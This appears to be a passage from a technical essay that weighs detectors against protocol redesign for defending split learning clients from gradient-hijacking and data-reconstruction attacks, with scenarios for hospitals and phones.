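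The designers of the three detectors are more hopeful. Erdoğan and colleagues write in their SplitGuard paper that clients who notice an attack early can stop training and "leave the attacker empty-handed". SplitOut, a later detector by Erdoğan and colleagues, also relies on stopping before the attack converges. Fu and colleagues built the attack that evades SplitGuard, but they blame SplitGuard's use of false labels rather than detection in general. They argue that a check that only examines the gradients is harder to design but also harder to evade.

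The two positions are closer than they sound. Pasquini and colleagues wrote before any of these detectors existed, and they say federated learning has simple checks that can at least stop unsophisticated attacks. The SplitGuard paper claims success only for a client that keeps its labels private and uses the method appropriately, perhaps together with differential privacy.

Proponents of redesign argue that the server determines the client's update, that the client cannot test the full model, that a server can adapt to any fixed test, and that even honestly computed gradients leak private data.

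### Control over the client's update

The chain rule gives the server control over any client that applies the gradients it receives, but a client can stop applying them. FSHA needed 1,000 to 3,000 batches in its first experiments, whereas SplitOut can detect an attack after 10 and Gradients Scrutinizer at step 59. Reconstructions at those points were still useless, so the attack succeeds only if the client keeps training long after either method could have detected it.

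This reply assumes that the hijack starts when the client running the detector begins training. Clients share their first layers, either by passing them on or by averaging them, so a server could complete the set-up on clients that run no detector. A client that joined afterwards would download layers that already suit the server's decoder, and the server could reconstruct its first batch. With batches of 64, 640 images would pass before SplitOut could raise an alarm. The server could also send honest gradients during that time, so the detector would find nothing wrong.

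The experiments on the three detectors don't include a server that hijacks some clients and spares others. Erdoğan and colleagues suggest that clients who trust one another could let one of them run SplitGuard for all, which would limit the harm from false labels. But if the server worked out which client was running the test, it could train honestly with that client and hijack the rest. The argument from speed therefore holds only if every client runs a detector from the start.

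It also concerns only images. Inferring a single attribute takes fewer iterations than reconstructing an image, and the detection studies did not measure how much a server could infer about an attribute such as a patient's sex before the client stopped.

### Testing without the full model

Pasquini and colleagues are right that a client can't verify the model's accuracy without the server's help. The detectors avoid this problem by examining the gradients the client receives, and they caught plain FSHA without access to the server's layers.

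A client that doesn't know the whole architecture still has trouble detecting an attack, because it has to distinguish honest gradients from malicious ones. Shabbir and colleagues note that monitoring works only as well as the client's profile of normal training. A client that knows the whole architecture can build this profile itself. For SplitGuard, it can simulate an honest server and one that uses random labels, train the network against each on its own data, and choose settings that separate the two. Erdoğan and colleagues think such a client could raise the threshold from 0.9 to 0.95. A client that doesn't know the architecture has to guess it, and then needs more data or loses accuracy, as SplitOut's tests with a mismatched network showed.

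### Adapting to a known test

SplitSpy shows that a server can adapt to one test, which doesn't prove that it can adapt to every test. Gradients Scrutinizer, for example, withstood four attacks designed to evade it.

Those who favor patching argue that a server can evade detection only by weakening its attack. A server that returned only honest gradients would pass every gradient test but would no longer be hijacking the client's training. Fu and colleagues describe a trade-off in which giving more weight to the honest gradient makes the attack harder to detect but reduces how much data it recovers. The case for patching therefore depends on whether any mixture of honest and malicious gradients both passes the test and yields usable data.

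Mixing in the honest gradient does not always weaken the attack much. The mixed attack still produced images that Fu and colleagues call "reasonably good" when no detector interfered, even though the honest gradient, which shrinks during training, had a nominal weight of 80%. In the SplitGuard experiments, however, an attack weight of 1% left the server with images that looked random.

SplitSpy mainly requires extra time and computing power. Its server updates an honest model 20 times for every update of the client's. It also leaves out of the attack the examples that look most like tests, starting with 40% of all examples and falling to 10% as the honest model improves. Leaving out more examples means that the attack needs more steps, but the final images are about as good as FSHA's. A server chosen for its computing power can probably handle the extra work.

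Clients can also adapt, by running more than one detector. In the SplitOut experiments against SplitSpy, the client ran both SplitGuard and SplitOut, with SplitOut examining only the batches that had true labels. SplitOut caught every attack that SplitGuard would have missed. However, running two detectors also produces more false alarms. On CIFAR-100, SplitGuard's voting rule stopped 11% of honest runs and SplitOut stopped 14%. If their errors are independent, a client that stops when either detector raises an alarm will stop 1 − 0.89 × 0.86 ≈ 23% of honest runs.

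SplitOut has another advantage against an adaptive server. The method is public, but the sample of honest gradients never leaves the client, so the server can't compute the client's exact score before it sends a gradient. The sample works a little like a secret key, but cryptographers can estimate how hard a real key is to guess, while nobody has measured how closely a server could imitate SplitOut's sample using shadow data.

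### Leakage from honest training

Supporters of patching have the most trouble answering the claim that even honest gradients leak data, because their detectors were never meant to address that leakage. *A Stealthy Wrongdoer* showed that a passive server could recover images almost as good as FSHA's without triggering Gradients Scrutinizer.

This claim supports only redesigns that hide the activations, such as secret sharing or secure hardware. A local loss takes control of the client's layers away from the main server, and a zero-knowledge proof can show that a gradient is correct, but both leave the activations readable. "Rethinking the entire protocol" could mean any of these designs, and a client that chose one only to stop forged gradients could remain as exposed to passive attacks as a client that installed a detector.

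Both patches and redesigns can fail through a channel their designers overlooked. Politis and Pappas found that the gradient revealed every decoy in a system that had passed a test of only its activations.

### Low cost and compatibility

The first argument for patching is that it has little effect on training. With SplitGuard, accuracy after three epochs was within one percentage point of ordinary training on all four image datasets when every label in a fake batch was false. The largest drop at any setting was 1.7 points, on CIFAR-10 with half the labels false. Gradients Scrutinizer doesn't interfere with training. Training on secret shares, by comparison, took more than 100 times as long as plain split learning.

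A client can also install a detector without the server's cooperation. Erdoğan and colleagues say SplitOut adds a small amount of bookkeeping code to an existing training program and uses an outlier detector from scikit-learn, a popular Python library. Proofs and secret sharing need new software on the server, which a dishonest operator has no reason to install. Clients can refuse to use such an operator only if they have an alternative.

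One redesign is nearly as easy to adopt. A client can train its layers on a local loss and discard the returned gradient, without any change to the server. The main server then has no influence over the update, so the client doesn't need a detector that might raise false alarms. If several clients share their layers, they would have to agree on the same small output network. Compatibility is therefore a weak reason to prefer a detector. Accuracy may be a better one, since the studies that found little or no drop in accuracy with a local loss cover a limited range of image networks.

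### Deterrence

A detector might also protect clients by discouraging attacks, if the server has a reputation to lose, as *ZORRO* assumes.

Suppose a successful attack is worth G to the server, exposure would cost it R, and the chance of exposure is d. The attack is worthwhile only if

(1 − d)G > dR.

If d is 98%, a loss of just over 2% of G is enough to deter the server. If the server can evade the detector and d falls to 2%, the loss must exceed 49 times G. Deterrence therefore depends heavily on how well the detector performs against the best available attack, and its performance against plain FSHA is a poor guide to that.

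An alarm also doesn't prove to outsiders that the server is malicious. The client computes its detection score from private data, so outsiders can't check the score without seeing those data or trusting the client. An accused operator can point to the detector's published false positive rate. Alarms from several hospitals at once would be more convincing, but they could still all be false alarms with the same cause.

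To provide stronger evidence, the server would have to sign each gradient and commit to its weights, so that an auditor could later recompute the gradients it should have sent. Clients who added these requirements would be starting to redesign the protocol rather than patching it.

### What a client does after an alarm

The chance that an alarm signals a real attack depends on the prior chance that the server is dishonest. The table assumes that the detector catches every attack and uses SplitOut's false positive rates on the two CIFAR datasets. The prior chances are invented.

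| Chance that the server is dishonest | 2% false alarms (CIFAR-10) | 14% false alarms (CIFAR-100) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 34% | 7% |
| 30% | 96% | 75% |

The last two columns show the chance that an alarm is genuine. For a server that is almost certainly honest, 93% of alarms would be false at the higher error rate. A hospital that knew this and couldn't train the model alone would be tempted to ignore the alarm, and the detector would then protect nobody, however early it reacted. Clients can make this less likely by agreeing before training on what they will do after an alarm, such as restarting with another operator, but the second run costs money and may set off another false alarm.

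Erdoğan and colleagues recommend SplitGuard's fastest and most error-prone rule when the data are highly sensitive and the client distrusts the server. The table supports this advice. False alarms matter less when the client has good reason to be suspicious or would lose little by leaving.

Even a client that always stops training when its detector flags an attack isn't guaranteed to be safe. The detection rates come from at most 100 runs per attack and cover only attacks that researchers had already thought of. In 2022, Erdoğan and colleagues knew of only two papers on hijacking and warned that more sophisticated attacks might escape SplitGuard. SplitSpy, one such attack, appeared within months. Most cryptographic guarantees offered for split learning don't cover hijacking either, because they assume that the server follows the protocol.

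### What the surveys recommend

Shabbir and colleagues, whose survey shares an author with SplitGuard and SplitOut, consider cryptography, noise and architectural changes generally sufficient against a semi-honest server, but call detection "often necessary" against a malicious one. They also say that effective defences must reduce the information that crosses the cut. They criticise many defences for assuming an adversary that is too well behaved, and many attacks for assuming one with more data or knowledge than a real attacker is likely to have.

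Khan and Michalas are closer to the redesign side. In their 2025 review, they describe the privacy risks of split learning (SL) as "built into the way SL operates". But they are cautious about the cryptographic alternatives, including function secret sharing, which they helped adapt for SL and consider "far from practical implementation".

Both surveys suggest dimensionality reduction, which means sending fewer numbers across the cut. This limits even a hijacking server, because the client's layers can't pass on more detail than the activations can hold. It offers little protection against attribute inference, since a single number can encode the answer to a yes-or-no question.

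In their 2026 survey, which covers language models, Liu and colleagues list the three detectors but rule out homomorphic encryption for now. They also call it "imperative" that the client compute the loss itself. That is good advice, but it isn't a reason to choose either patching or redesign, because FSHA works without the labels.

### What the software includes

Pasquini and colleagues name PySyft, an open-source library from the OpenMined community, as an early library to support split learning. Khan and Michalas mention SLPerf, a library for comparing the speed and accuracy of split learning methods. According to them, the survey published with SLPerf covers neither attacks nor privacy techniques.

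SplitGuard, Gradients Scrutinizer and SplitOut each have published code in a separate research repository, but no general-purpose split learning library appears to have adopted any of them. A client that wants a detector therefore has to connect research code to its own training program and choose the settings, which weakens the claim that patching is easy. This is still much less work than building a training system on secret shares.

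### Hospitals with a contracted server

Erdoğan and colleagues treat a group of healthcare providers as the best case for SplitGuard. The providers design the network, know its architecture and can keep their labels. They also have the resources to test a detector on their own data before training starts. A contract gives them a named operator they can sue and the right to audit that operator's machines.

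These advantages make hijacking less likely, but not copying. An operator that wants the data and fears exposure has good reason to send correct gradients and decode the activations in private. An employee or an intruder could also decode stored activations years later. Restricting what this server can read and keep is therefore more urgent. That could be done with secure hardware, if the hospitals trust its manufacturer, or with a storage limit that an auditor can check.

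If the activations must stay readable, a deep cut and a detector complement each other. Passive attacks become less effective as the client holds more layers, while FSHA works at every depth that Pasquini and colleagues tested but leaves traces in the gradients that a detector can look for. Hospitals can run more layers than phones can. The combination is still imperfect, because the passive attack SDAR produced recognisable images even at a deep cut.

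The hospitals could also take turns acting as the server instead of using a contractor, as Erdoğan and colleagues suggest for such groups. This suits hospitals that trust one another more than they trust an outside company, but each would see the others' activations during its turn.

Trust among the hospitals matters even if the server is honest. Pasquini and colleagues tested a malicious client that trained alongside ten honest ones and used the shared network to train an image generator. The malicious client divided its gradients by 100,000 before sending them, so that the server's layers barely changed, and multiplied the gradients it got back by the same number. After 10,000 iterations, it could generate typical images of a class that only other clients held. In one of the two datasets, each class was a person's face. Neither a detector aimed at the server nor a proof that the server's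 gradients are correct would stop this attack.

### Phones with an unknown server

Phones are the worst case for SplitGuard because an app's developer may both run the server and write the code on the phone. If the app can read the owner's photographs, it can upload them, and no change to split learning would prevent that.

Protection therefore has to start with the operating system. Erdoğan and colleagues think strict regulation would be needed, and a rule limiting apps to approved machine learning libraries. The operating system would also have to keep the raw data away from the app and run the client's layers itself. Compatibility is then no longer a reason to patch, because the phone needs new software either way and its maker could supply a redesigned protocol as easily as a detector.

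The detectors are also poorly suited to phones. In the local-loss experiments by Han and colleagues, each client held 50 or 60 images. A 1% sample for SplitOut would be less than one image. All 60 images would fit into a single batch, so Gradients Scrutinizer would need 59 passes through the data before its first decision. Most of the other clients are strangers, and the server may have invented some of them. The server could also have hijacked the shared layers before the phone joined. Its operator has little reputation to lose if it can return under another name.

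A local loss would keep the unknown server from steering the phone's layers, provided that the phone's maker or another trusted party averages those layers. The server could still try to decode the activations. Remote attestation fits this threat better, because it lets a phone check which program the server is running even if the owner doesn't know or trust the operator. The owner would still have to trust the hardware's manufacturer and whoever approved the program. If the server can't offer attestation, the safest choice for an owner with private photographs is not to take part.
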